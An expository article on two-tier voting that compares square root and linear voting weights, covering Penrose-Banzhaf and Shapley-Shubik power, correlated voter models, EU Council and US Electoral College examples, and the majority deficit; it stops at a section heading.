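# Square root and linear voting weights in two-tier voting: why independent preferences favour one and correlated preferences the other

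## Two-tier voting, weight and power, and what correlation does to a constituency's margin

A two-tier voting system makes a collective decision in two steps. Voters in separate constituencies (states, member countries, districts) first decide their own constituency's position. Each constituency then sends one delegate, or one bloc of votes, to a council that decides by weighted voting. Constituencies mostly differ in size, so the system's designers must choose how many votes each delegate gets. The mathematical literature mostly considers two rules. A constituency with four times the population of another gets twice as many votes under the square root rule and four times as many under the linear rule.

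Whether square root or linear weights do better depends to a surprising degree on whether voters' preferences are assumed to be independent. Maaser and Napel (2012), in *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter, and Welfare-maximizing Voting Weights*, describe the same pattern across models with quite different aims. Square root weights do best when each voter's preference is drawn independently from one common distribution, but linear weights often do best when voters in the same constituency tend to want the same thing. The reason is the size of a constituency's majority, meaning how many more people are on its winning side than on its losing side. For yes-or-no decisions, this can be shown in a few lines of algebra.

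### Two councils

The Council of the European Union, in which ministers vote for their countries, has prompted much of this research. It adopts about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority. According to the Council's *Qualified majority* page, a proposal passes when at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must also include at least four states, so a proposal that 24 states support passes even if they contain less than 65% of the population.

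The population test is a weighted vote with linear weights. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), Germany counts for 18.47% of the total in 2026 and Malta for 0.13%, a ratio of about 145 to 1, compared with about 12 to 1 under square root weights. The headcount test is also a weighted vote, with one vote per country. Together, the two tests are not equivalent to any single weighted vote. In *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule*, Ley and Merkert (2026) found eight weighted votes that, for the 28 members and 2014 population data, reproduce the rule exactly if a proposal has to pass all of them. Kober and Weltge had already shown that fewer than eight cannot do this.

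The rules this system replaced came much closer to a square root rule. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, fitted a power law to the old EU Council weights and got an exponent of 0.47. An exact square root rule would give 0.5. Germany then held 8.4% of the votes with 16.3% of the population.

The US Electoral College, which elects the president, lies nearer the linear end. Each state has as many electoral votes as members of Congress, which means two for its senators plus a number roughly proportional to its population. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral College* (2026), states have from 3 to 54 votes each, a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win, and 48 of the 50 states give all their votes to the winner of the statewide vote. Four times (1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016), the candidate with the most popular votes lost the electoral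 vote.

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact would make the weights irrelevant without changing them. Its member states promise that, once they control a majority of the electors, each will give all its electors to the winner of the nationwide vote. In November 2026 the campaign group National Popular Vote (2026) counted 18 states and the District of Columbia as members, with 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the 270 needed to bring the compact into force.

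### Why bloc voting makes the weights hard to choose

If delegations could split their votes, choosing voting weights would be a matter of rounding. A parliament gives each region seats in proportion to its population, the region's members vote on both sides of a question, and the totals in the chamber roughly match those in the country. Rounding the shares to whole seats is a real but limited mathematical problem. A delegate who casts all of a region's votes as a single bloc changes the problem, because the local minority's votes are counted for the side it opposed.

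Suppose a constituency of 25 million splits 13 million to 12 million in favour of a proposal, while all 4 million voters in another constituency oppose it. Overall, 13 million people are for the proposal and 16 million against. Delegations that could split their votes would come close to that result. With bloc votes, however, the council approves the proposal by 25 to 4 if weights are proportional to population, and by 5 to 2 if they are proportional to its square root. Kirsch and Langner (2012) point out in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* that no choice of weights always follows the popular majority. If a coalition of delegates can pass a proposal without the rest of the council, the proposal can pass with a bare majority in favour in each of the coalition's constituencies and everybody elsewhere opposed, which is against the will of most voters. A designer can therefore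 at most choose weights that do well on average over the proposals that might come up.

Constituencies of equal size would avoid the difficulty. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) gives the example of the US House of Representatives, whose districts have nearly equal populations and one vote each. But national borders, such as those of Germany and Malta, cannot be redrawn to equalise populations. Maaser and Napel add that boundaries often follow geography, language or religion, which also make people inside a boundary likely to resemble each other more than they resemble people outside it. The assumption of independent preferences is therefore most doubtful in the unions that need unequal weights.

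### Weight, quota and power

A delegate's voting weight is the number of votes the delegate casts. The quota is the share of the total weight that a proposal needs to pass, and a quota of one half usually means that it needs more than half. Neither number alone determines a delegate's influence, which the literature measures by voting power, the probability that a member's vote is decisive. A vote is decisive when the other members have split so that the proposal passes if this member votes yes and fails if this member votes no.

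The probability that a member's vote is decisive depends on how the other members are assumed to vote, and two assumptions have become standard. In 1946 the British statistician Lionel Penrose assumed that every other member independently votes yes or no with probability one half. Every split of the other members into yes and no votes is then equally likely, and the resulting probability is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. The lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at an equivalent measure in 1965, unaware of Penrose's work. Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, distinguish it from the Banzhaf index, which is the same measure rescaled so that the members' values add up to one.

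Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the other assumption in 1954. Under it, members join a yes coalition one at a time, and every order of joining is equally likely. In each order, exactly one member brings the coalition up to the quota. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which that member does so. The index is a special case of the Shapley value, a general method in game theory for dividing what a group achieves according to each member's average contribution over all orders.

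A stock example, which the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* also uses, has three members, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and needs 51 votes to pass a proposal. A can pass a proposal with either of the others, but B and C together have only 50 votes. A is therefore decisive unless both others vote no, so its probability of being decisive is 3/4 under Penrose's assumption. B is decisive only if A votes yes and C votes no, and C only if A votes yes and B votes no, so each has probability 1/4. Of the six orders in which the members can join, B completes the winning coalition in A-B-C, C in A-C-B, and A in the other four.

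| Member | Weight | Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| B | 49 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |

B has 49 times the votes of C and exactly the same power. A has one vote more than B and three or four times the power, depending on the measure. A council of three is an extreme case. Under certain conditions, the ratios of power approach the ratios of weight as a council grows, which is the limit theorem Lindner and Machover set out to prove. In a small council, a rule for weights can still be quite different from a rule for power.

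The two measures also correspond to different assumptions about correlation. Suppose all three members have the same probability p of voting yes, and p varies from proposal to proposal, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a fixed p, member B is decisive with probability p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over all values of p. Member A is decisive with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 2/3. These averages are the Shapley-Shubik values. The mathematician Philip Straffin showed in general that the Penrose-Banzhaf measure corresponds to independent voters and the Shapley-Shubik index to voters who share a leaning of unknown strength. Kirsch and Langner build on this result.

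### What the weights are for

"Best" weights can mean at least three things, and models with different aims can recommend different weights for the same union.

A designer may want equal influence, meaning that every voter in every constituency has the same probability of deciding the outcome. A voter decides the outcome when their vote tips the constituency and the constituency's delegate then tips the council. This is extremely unlikely for any voter, but the probability can differ greatly between constituencies. Kurz and colleagues interpret the US Supreme Court's demand for an "equally effective voice" in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) in this way, and they trace the concern for equal influence back to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787.

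Or the aim may be for the council to come as close as possible to what a referendum of all voters would have decided. There are several ways to measure closeness, such as the probability that the council and the popular majority disagree, or the number of voters left on the losing side when they do.

Economists tend to aim for the highest total welfare, meaning the largest expected sum of everybody's satisfaction with the decisions. Unlike majority agreement, this counts how much people care as well as how many are on each side. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, sort the literature by these same objectives and find a switch from square root towards linear weights for each.

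Whichever aim they choose, designers normally reason from behind a veil of ignorance. They ignore what Germans or Californians want this year and treat every voter as equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal. This assumption doesn't settle whether two voters from the same constituency are more likely than not to agree, and the models differ on that point.

### A union of five constituencies

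An example union has five constituencies, with populations of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 million, or 55 million in all. The square root weights are whole numbers because the populations are perfect squares.

| Population (millions) | Share of population | Square root weight | Share of weight | Linear weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1 | 6.7% | 1 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 2 | 13.3% | 4 | 7.3% |
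| 9 | 16.4% | 3 | 20.0% | 9 | 16.4% |
| 16 | 29.1% | 4 | 26.7% | 16 | 29.1% |
| 25 | 45.5% | 5 | 33.3% | 25 | 45.5% |

The square root rule shifts weight towards smaller constituencies. The largest constituency drops from 45.5% of the weight to a third, and the smallest nearly quadruples its share. If the constituencies of 25 and 4 million want a proposal and the other three do not, the proposal passes under linear weights by 29 to 26 and fails under square root weights by 7 to 8. This is the only one of the sixteen ways to divide the five constituencies into two camps that gives different results under the two rules, because power in such a small council follows weight only loosely.

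The council can also pass a proposal that most of the union's population opposes. With linear weights, bare majorities in the constituencies of 25 and 4 million can carry a proposal even if everyone else opposes it. That takes just over 14.5 million people, about 26% of the population. With square root weights, the winning coalition with the smallest population consists of the constituencies of 16, 9 and 1 million, where bare majorities total just over 13 million people, about 24%. These are worst cases, and how often anything like them occurs depends on how lopsided votes within a constituency usually are.

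### The margin

A constituency's margin is the number of yes voters minus the number of no voters. For yes-or-no decisions, all three aims depend on it. A voter is decisive within the constituency only when the margin among the other local voters is zero. How far a bloc vote departs from the popular count depends on the size of the local margin. When the council sides with a constituency, it satisfies more people there than it disappoints, and the difference is the size of the margin. In Kirsch and Langner's terms, a delegate on balance represents only the margin, because the delegate speaks for the local majority and against the local minority.

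Let X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ be the votes of the n people in a constituency, with +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. The margin S is their sum. A proposal and its opposite are equally likely to come up, so each vote has mean 0 and variance 1. Let r be the correlation between the votes of two people in the constituency. This correlation equals the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, so they agree with probability (1 + r)/2, which is half the time at r = 0 and always at r = 1.

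The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the sum of all the covariances. There are n variances, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different voters, each with covariance r. Hence

Var(S) = n + n(n − 1)r = n(1 + (n − 1)r).

The correlation need not be the same for every pair of voters. If neighbours agree more often than strangers do, r is the average over all pairs. In a large electorate, r cannot be negative enough to matter, because a variance cannot be negative and so r must be at least −1/(n − 1).

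With r = 0, the variance of the margin is n and its standard deviation is √n. Yes and no votes mostly cancel out, so quadrupling the population only doubles the typical margin. With positive r, the variance has one part that grows like n and another that grows like n². The two parts are about equal when n is near 1/r. Once n is well above 1/r, the n² part dominates and the standard deviation is close to n√r, so quadrupling the population quadruples the typical margin.

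For independent voters the expected size of the margin, with its sign ignored, follows from the central limit theorem. When n is large, S/√n behaves like a standard normal variable, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8. So

E|S| ≈ √(2n/π) ≈ 0.8√n.

The approximation is good even for small groups. For 101 voters, the exact expected margin is 8.04 votes and the formula gives 8.02. In a constituency of one million, the expected margin is about 800 votes.

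### How little correlation it takes

The simplest source of correlation is a mood that the whole constituency shares. Suppose that on each proposal, every member of the constituency has the same probability p of voting yes, and that given p the members vote independently. Local newspapers, an affected industry or a popular governor may push p above one half on some proposals and below it on others. Kirsch and Langner call this the collective bias model. The correlation between two voters comes entirely from variation in p and, with votes coded as +1 and −1, equals four times the variance of p.

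Suppose p has a standard deviation of one percentage point. On a typical proposal the yes-probability is then about 49% or 51%, and it only occasionally falls below 48% or above 52%. The variance of p is 0.0001 and r is 0.0004. Two people from this constituency agree 50.02% of the time, compared with 50% for two independent coin-tossers. A survey that asked pairs of neighbours about a single proposal could not realistically detect the difference.

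Yet 1/r is only 2,500. In a village of 100 voters the correlation hardly matters, and the margin has a standard deviation of 10.2 where independence would make it 10. At 2,500 voters it is 71 against 50. At 10,000 voters it is 224 against 100. For a constituency of one million the standard deviation is about 20,000, against 1,000 under independence. The union looks like this:

| Population (millions) | Standard deviation of the margin, r = 0 | Standard deviation of the margin, r = 0.0004 |
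|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,025 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 80,025 |
| 9 | 3,000 | 180,025 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 320,025 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 500,025 |

The margins in the middle column are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 5, the same as the square root weights. Those in the last column are within a fraction of a percent of the ratio 1 : 4 : 9 : 16 : 25, which is that of the linear weights. Whether weights should follow margins depends on the aim.

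The expected absolute margin differs from the standard deviation and is more useful for some purposes. Under the shared mood, the expected margin depends somewhat on how p varies. For the constituency of one million, it is about 16,000 votes if p follows a normal distribution, and about 17,000 if p is equally likely to lie anywhere within a band around one half. It grows with population in the same way in both cases. Kirsch and Langner show that for large n the expected margin is n times the average strength of the bias, unless the bias is always exactly zero.

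This result requires the constant to be the same in large and small constituencies. Suppose moods are weaker in bigger places, say because they contain more regions and industries that pull in different directions, and the standard deviation of p is one percentage point in the constituency of one million but only half a point in the constituency of four million. Then r is 0.0001 in the larger one, and its margin has a standard deviation of about 40,050, which is again twice that of the smaller one. Correlation contributes far more to the margin in both places than the coin-tossing part does, but the margin still grows with the square root of population. If r declines with size, but less steeply than this, the growth falls somewhere between the two rules. The comparison between constituencies therefore depends on how r changes with size as well as on whether it is zero. Election returns are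 the obvious place to look for evidence of that change.

If r does stay the same across sizes, the case for square root growth is fragile. The coin-tossing part makes up half or more of the variance in a constituency of one million only if r is no larger than one in a million, which means that p varies with a standard deviation of at most 0.05 percentage points. For 25 million people, the limit is 0.01 percentage points. Kurz and colleagues make a similar point about their own model, which has a scale of policies instead of a yes or no. They note that even weak correlation gives a linear result if constituencies are as large as they are in most real applications.

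## Equal influence on a yes-or-no decision: Penrose's rule and its correlated counterpart

A voter's influence is the chance that the other local voters tie, which makes the voter decisive in the constituency, multiplied by the chance that the delegate is decisive in the council. Equal influence requires this product to be the same in every constituency. Ties are less likely in larger constituencies, so their delegates need more power. How much more depends on how fast the chance of a tie falls as population grows.

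Penrose (1946), in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*, solved the problem for independent voters. He had the new United Nations in mind and imagined an assembly in which each nation has one spokesman, who votes as the majority at home does. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, suspect that his work was forgotten partly because the Cold War ended hopes of a world government. Penrose measured a person's power by how far their chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. He stated without proof that this excess is half their chance of being decisive.

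Let α be the probability that the other voters tie. If they tie, our voter decides the result and is on the winning side. If they don't, the others have already decided it, and a voter whose choice is independent of theirs agrees with the result half the time. The chance of winning is therefore α + (1 − α)/2, or 1/2 + α/2. In a 1952 book, Penrose doubled his measure of power from α/2 to α. The formula assumes independence, and without it the chance of winning and the chance of being decisive are no longer linked in this way.

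### The chance of a tie

Take a constituency with an odd number n of voters, and write the number of other voters, n − 1, as 2r. If each of them independently votes yes or no with probability one half, all 2²ʳ patterns of votes are equally likely. The number of patterns with exactly r yes votes is (2r)!/(r!)², so

α = (2r)! / ((r!)² 2²ʳ).

Stirling's approximation replaces k! by √(2πk)(k/e)ᵏ. The numerator becomes √(4πr)(2r/e)²ʳ and (r!)² becomes 2πr(r/e)²ʳ. Nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

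α ≈ 1/√(πr) ≈ √(2/(πn)).

For 101 voters the exact value is 0.0796 and the approximation gives 0.0794. Quadrupling the population halves a voter's chance of facing a tie, from about 1 in 1,253 proposals in a constituency of one million to about 1 in 2,507 in a constituency of four million.

Under Penrose's assumption, votes in different constituencies are also independent, and each delegate is as likely to vote yes as no. A delegate is then decisive in the council with probability β, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure from the previous section, and a voter's influence on the final decision is αβ. To keep αβ equal across constituencies, β must be proportional to √n. If the delegate of one million people is decisive on 10% of proposals, the delegate of four million must be decisive on 20%, and a voter in either constituency is then decisive on about one proposal in 12,500. Giving the larger constituency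 four times the power would make its voters twice as influential as those in the smaller one.

### Power, not weight

Penrose's rule sets a condition on β, and voting weights may not produce the β it requires, as the example union of five constituencies shows. With square root weights, a proposal needs 8 of the 15 votes. Of the 16 ways in which the other four delegates can vote, the five delegates, from the smallest constituency to the largest, are decisive in 2, 2, 6, 6 and 10. These counts are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3 : 3 : 5, whereas Penrose's rule requires 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 5. As a result, voters in the constituency of 4 million have half as much influence as those in the constituencies of 1, 9 and 25 million, and voters in the constituency of 16 million have three quarters as much.

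Adjusting the weights can't fix this. Five delegates who decide by weighted majority, with no ties possible, can divide power in only seven ways (ignoring which delegate gets which share), and none of these gives the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 5.

Power can match voting weight more closely in larger councils. Luther Martin worried in 1787 that the thirteen states' delegations to the House of Representatives would vote as blocs, and Felsenthal and Machover report that their power would then have been almost exactly proportional to their votes. In *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, Grimmett (2018) calculated that in a council of the 27 EU members with square root weights and a simple majority, Germany would hold 10.4% of the total power with 10.0% of the weight, and every member's share of power would lie within 5% of its share of weight. Penrose gave an approximation in 1952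 that links power to weight in large councils.

### Banzhaf's rediscovery

Banzhaf reached the same measure through American constitutional law. After the US Supreme Court's equal-vote rulings of the early 1960s, weighted voting seemed a way to comply without redrawing districts. Banzhaf set out to show that the number of votes a representative holds is a poor guide to the representative's power.

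Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, gave all combinations of votes equal weight because nobody can say in advance which will occur most often. He said explicitly that the resulting measure describes the rules and the distribution of population. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state may have no practical chance of affecting an election, but Banzhaf attributed that to how other citizens use their votes, which he thought the designer of a voting system should not try to correct.

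For the Electoral College, he used a computer to count the arrangements in which each state's bloc was decisive, then multiplied by a resident's chance of being decisive within the state, using census populations in place of the number of voters. A voter in New York had 3.312 times the power of a voter in the least favoured part of the country, which contradicted the common view that the system favours small states. Larger states' voters have more power because their chance of being decisive within the state falls only with the square root of its population. A state with four times the population of another has somewhat less than four times the electoral votes and, roughly, a corresponding amount of power, but its voters are half as likely to be decisive at home. Each of them therefore has a little under twice the power of a voter in the smaller state.

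Felsenthal and Machover note that Banzhaf in effect proved Penrose's rule in 1966 without stating it. New York's highest court adopted his approach and required computer analyses of weighted voting plans. The US Supreme Court did not adopt it, and American interest in the subject declined after *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971).

### More than two tiers

Multiplying the probabilities also works for longer chains of representation if every vote along the way is balanced, a condition that Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024) identify in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*. A vote is balanced if, whenever a group of voters is too small to win, everybody outside the group can win. A simple majority without ties is balanced, but a rule that needs 60 of 100 votes is not, because a group of 55 and the remaining 45 both fail. If a constituency needs a supermajority to say yes, its delegate says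 yes less than half the time, and the combinations of delegates one tier up are no longer equally likely. The paper's extended index corrects for this by weighting each combination by the number of ways the voters below can produce it. The two-tier product still holds when the council uses a qualified majority, as long as each constituency decides by simple majority.

Their worked example is Slovenia's National Council, in which voters elect local councillors, local councillors elect national councillors, and national councillors vote on legislation. The municipality of Velenje has 10,039 voters and 33 local councillors, and the capital, Ljubljana, has 65,041 voters and 45 councillors. Multiplied across the three stages, a Velenje voter's influence is 0.00796 × 0.140 × 0.125, or about one in 7,200, which is three times a Ljubljana voter's. The square root of the population ratio accounts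 for a factor of 2.5, and the size of the local councils accounts for the rest. The calculation is greatly simplified, because it assumes that a yes-or-no majority of all 10,039 voters settles one councillor's position, although those voters elect 33 councillors between them.

### A shared mood

Penrose's result holds when every voter tosses a fair coin. It also holds when each voter's probability of voting yes is random, with a mean of one half, and independent of everyone else's, because the votes are still independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The result changes when voters share one random probability.

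In the collective bias model, let g be the probability density of the shared yes-probability p. For a given p the chance of a tie among the other 2r voters is

((2r)!/(r!)²) pʳ(1 − p)ʳ.

At p = 1/2 the probability of a tie equals Penrose's value, but it falls sharply as p moves away from one half. In a constituency of one million, a tie is about 10⁸⁷ times less likely at p = 0.49 than at p = 0.5, so nearly all ties happen on proposals for which p is within a tenth of a percentage point of one half.

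As n grows, the peak of this curve falls like 1/√n and its width shrinks like 1/√n as well. The area under it is exactly 1/(2r + 1), which is 1/n. Because g hardly changes within such a narrow window, averaging over p gives

P(tie) ≈ g(1/2)/n.

If all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely, g(1/2) is 1 and the chance of a tie is exactly 1/n. The statisticians I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer worked out the effect in 1975, and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981) did so independently in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*.

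For equal influence, the delegate's power must now be proportional to n/g(1/2). If g is the same everywhere, power must be proportional to population. This is the linear counterpart of Penrose's rule, and like his it is a rule for power. With the mild mood of the previous section, in which p is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chances of facing a tie are:

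| Population (millions) | Independent voters | Shared mood | Power needed, independent | Power needed, shared mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,253 | 1 in 25,100 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,507 | 1 in 100,300 | 2 | 4 |
| 25 | 1 in 6,267 | 1 in 626,700 | 5 | 25 |

If p is normally distributed, one formula covers both columns. The margin is approximately normal with variance n(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is again the correlation between two voters, so the chance of a tie is about √(2/π)/√(n(1 + nr)). The power needed grows like √n when nr is far below 1 and like n when it is far above 1.

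In the example union, weights proportional to population do not produce power proportional to population. With weights of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 and 28 votes needed, the delegates are decisive in 0, 4, 4, 4 and 12 of the 16 cases. The smallest constituency's million voters have no influence, because their delegate's single vote would be decisive only if the others' votes added up to 27, and no combination does.

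The linear rule also depends on the density of the mood at p = 1/2. In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) consider models in which the variance of the yes share falls with population like n^(−a). If the distribution keeps its shape as it narrows, the power needed grows like n^(1 − a/2). This gives the square root rule at a = 1, the linear rule at a = 0, and an intermediate rule for 0 < a < 1.

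The philosopher Toby Ord gives a lower bound on the chance of a tie in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). He assumes only that the distribution of the vote share has a single peak. On at least one side of one half, the density then never rises above its value at one half. Its average on that side is twice the probability that the side wins, so the density at one half is at least twice the probability that the underdog wins. If the underdog has a 10% chance, a voter's chance of facing a tie is at least about 1/(5n). Ord notes that the bound covers a single simple-majority vote, such as the contest within one state, and that one would have to combine it with the state's own chance of being decisive. Actual returns roughly fit the 1/n pattern. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* reports that one-vote margins become rarer in inverse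 relation to the size of the election, except among the smallest elections.

The bound does not apply to two-peaked moods. In an example from Grimmett, p is always either 1/3 or 2/3. Even with 1,001 voters, the chance that the other 1,000 split evenly and leave one voter decisive is below one in 10²⁷. To equalise influence between constituencies of one and four million, the larger one's delegate would need to be more powerful by a factor with over 76,000 digits. No council can provide that, so equal influence gives no usable rule for constituencies that are never closely divided.

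### Which assumption is the neutral one?

Both Penrose's assumption and the uniform mood can seem to represent ignorance about how people will vote. Penrose treats every combination of individual votes as equally likely, whereas a uniform p makes every total of yes votes equally likely. In a small committee the difference is modest. With a million voters, Penrose's assumption implies a yes share between 49.9% and 50.1% on about 95% of proposals, which is a very definite prediction for an assumption that is supposed to represent ignorance.

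Penrose conceded in 1952 that his assumption doesn't match the facts as usually understood. He argued that nobody can easily foresee what an elected representative will have to decide, so voting is more random than it looks to the voter. This is a fair reason to expect each vote to go either way with equal probability, but a much weaker reason to expect neighbours to vote independently, since two people can be unpredictable and still respond to the same events. Felsenthal and Machover object that a common p treats voters as clones, and so builds in information about them that a constitution's designer should leave out. The objection has some force against the uniform mood, which makes landslides commonplace. But the linear rule doesn't depend on the uniform mood, since it follows even when p varies by a single percentage point.

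### Correlation between pairs of voters

Kaniovski (2007), in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, starts from correlation directly instead of from a mood. Every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, and every pair of other voters has the same correlation c. Many joint distributions satisfy these conditions, and he takes the one closest to independence, in the sense of least squares. The chance of a tie then equals Penrose's value multiplied by 1 − c(n − 1)/2. For two constituencies i and j, equal influence requires

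βᵢ/βⱼ ≈ √(nᵢ/nⱼ) × (2 − cⱼnⱼ)/(2 − cᵢnᵢ).

If voters' preferences are uncorrelated, the rule for equal influence is Penrose's rule. A delegate needs more power than Penrose's rule prescribes if the constituency is large or its voters have similar preferences.

The formula works only if c is at most 2/(n − 1), because a larger c would make some probabilities negative. For a constituency of one million, the limit is two in a million. The mood with a standard deviation of one percentage point has a correlation of 0.0004, which is 200 times that limit. Even within its range, the formula gives different results from the mood model. For constituencies of one and four million with a common correlation of one in ten million, the larger one needs 2.4 times the power under the formula and 2.3 times under a normally distributed mood with the same correlation. At four in ten million, it needs 8 times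 the power under the formula and 2.7 times under the mood model.

The two agree when correlation is very weak, because 1/√(1 + nr) is then close to 1 − nr/2. They differ at stronger correlations because the chance of a tie depends on the whole distribution of the margin, not just on the pairwise correlation, and Kaniovski's distribution moves probability away from the centre faster than a mood does. His rule is best read as a first correction to Penrose's for voters who are nearly independent. It shows the direction of the error but doesn't lead to the linear rule.

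### Two meanings of influence

Once votes are correlated, "influence" becomes ambiguous, and Grimmett distinguishes two definitions. Absolute influence, the α of the calculations above, is the probability that switching one person's vote would change the result, with everyone else's votes unchanged. Conditional influence, κ, is the probability that the proposal passes given that the person votes yes, minus the probability that it passes given that the person votes no.

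With independent votes, absolute influence α and conditional influence κ are equal. With a shared mood they differ greatly, because a person's vote is then evidence of how others are voting. If all values of p are equally likely, α is 1/n but κ is close to one half. In a constituency of one million, knowing one person's vote raises the chance of guessing the result correctly from 50% to 75%, although that vote had almost no effect on the result. Under the mild mood, a voter in a constituency of the same size has an absolute influence of 0.00004 and a conditional influence of 0.016.

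Penrose's original definition contained both the amount by which a voter's chance of winning exceeds one half, which is always κ/2, and half the voter's chance of being decisive, which is α/2. The two are equal when votes are independent, but not in general.

The expected size of the margin is nκ, the number of voters times the conditional influence of each. A voter on the winning side adds one to the size of the margin and a voter on the losing side subtracts one, so each voter contributes κ on average. This holds whatever the correlation, provided that all voters are in the same position and a proposal is as likely as its opposite. For 101 independent voters, the expected margin is 101 × 0.0796 = 8.04 votes, as in the previous section.

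Penrose's second argument for the square root was that a delegate's weight should reflect the average margin among the voters they represent. Grimmett concludes that this argument gives weights proportional to nκ, whether votes are correlated or independent. These weights are proportional to √n under independence and to n under a mood that is equally strong everywhere, including the two-peaked mood for which absolute influence fails.

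Weights proportional to nκ don't, however, equalise conditional influence. If constituencies are independent of each other, a voter's conditional influence on the council's decision is κβ. Keeping that constant requires β to be proportional to 1/κ. Under a shared mood of equal strength κ is the same in every constituency, so every delegate would need the same power, whatever the population:

| | Independent voters | p uniform between 0 and 1 | p either 1/3 or 2/3 |
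|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute influence α | 0.8/√n | 1/n | exponentially small |
| Conditional influence κ | 0.8/√n | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Power that equalises absolute influence | √n | n | exponential in n |
| Power that equalises conditional influence | √n | equal for all | equal for all |
| Weight equal to the expected margin, nκ | √n | n | n |

Under independence the three prescriptions coincide, so they were easy to treat as one. Under correlation, two of them move towards the linear rule and the third towards one vote per constituency. They also differ for constituencies of equal size. If weights follow nκ, a constituency with the two-peaked mood should have two thirds of the weight of one with the uniform mood, but if the aim is equal absolute influence, it should have vastly more power.

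Grimmett leaves open which definition is correct. He finds absolute influence natural for a thought experiment in free will, in which one person votes independently of everybody else, and notes that conditional influence contains very little information about any individual's power. This is a reason to use α if the designer wants every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the outcome. A voter who is usually on the winning side because their neighbours think as they do has a satisfactory delegate, but the result would have been the same if they had stayed at home.

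## Agreement with the popular majority: the majority deficit and its variants

A council can give all voters the same influence and still decide against most of them. Felsenthal and Machover mention unanimity as an extreme case in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers*. Under unanimity, every voter has equal power, but one objector can block what everybody else wants, so about half of all decisions go against the majority. They treat agreement with the popular majority as a separate aim, which they call majoritarianism.

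### How a council outvotes a majority

Linear and square root weights give different results in the example union only when the constituencies of 25 and 4 million vote one way and the other three vote the other way. If those two favour a proposal, it passes under linear weights and fails under square root weights. The local margins, which bloc votes don't show, determine which decision matches the popular majority. The table gives two possible sets of margins, in millions of voters.

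| Population (millions) | Margin if support is narrow | Margin if support is wide |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 16 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Whole union | −1.4 | +3.2 |

If support is narrow, linear weights pass a proposal that a majority of 1.4 million opposes, and if support is wide, square root weights block one that a majority of 3.2 million wants.

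The choice between the two rules therefore depends on which camp usually has the larger combined margin. By typical margins, the camp of three leads 8 to 7 if voters are independent, and the camp of two leads 29 to 26 under a shared mood of equal strength everywhere.

The 2000 US presidential election worked in the same way. Al Gore received 543,895 more votes than George W. Bush (Beisbart and Bovens, 2011, *Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems*), but Bush won the Electoral College. His narrow state victories counted as much as wide ones would have. Florida gave him all 25 of its electoral votes although he led there by only 537 votes.

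### Three measures of disagreement

Felsenthal and Machover (1999), in *Minimizing the mean majority deficit*, measure disagreement with the popular majority by the majority deficit, which is the size of the majority camp minus the number of citizens who agree with the council's decision. The deficit is zero when the council sides with the majority, and it was 543,895 in the 2000 US presidential election. The mean majority deficit is its average over all possible proposals.

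In *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, Kirsch (2007) looks for the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the council's weighted vote (the weights cast for a proposal minus those cast against it) and the margin that a referendum would have produced. His later work calls this average the democracy deficit.

This measure penalises a council that votes unanimously for something that only 51% of the public wants. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, argue that the penalty is justified because the other 49% may feel that nobody in the council represents them, which could feed populist resentment. This argument is not very strong for yes-or-no decisions, since a proposal that passes narrowly takes effect just as fully as one that passes unanimously.

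Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2003), in *Fair and Efficient Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union*, count only how often the council decides against the popular majority, an event called a reversal or referendum paradox. Merlin, one of the co-authors, argues in *Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union* (2013) that the public would accept this criterion more easily than one based on power or utility, and that people would lose confidence in a union that often suffered reversals. He acknowledges that the criterion ignores the size of reversals. Beisbart and Bovens prefer the mean majority deficit because they consider a small reversal better than a large one.

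### Kirsch's weights

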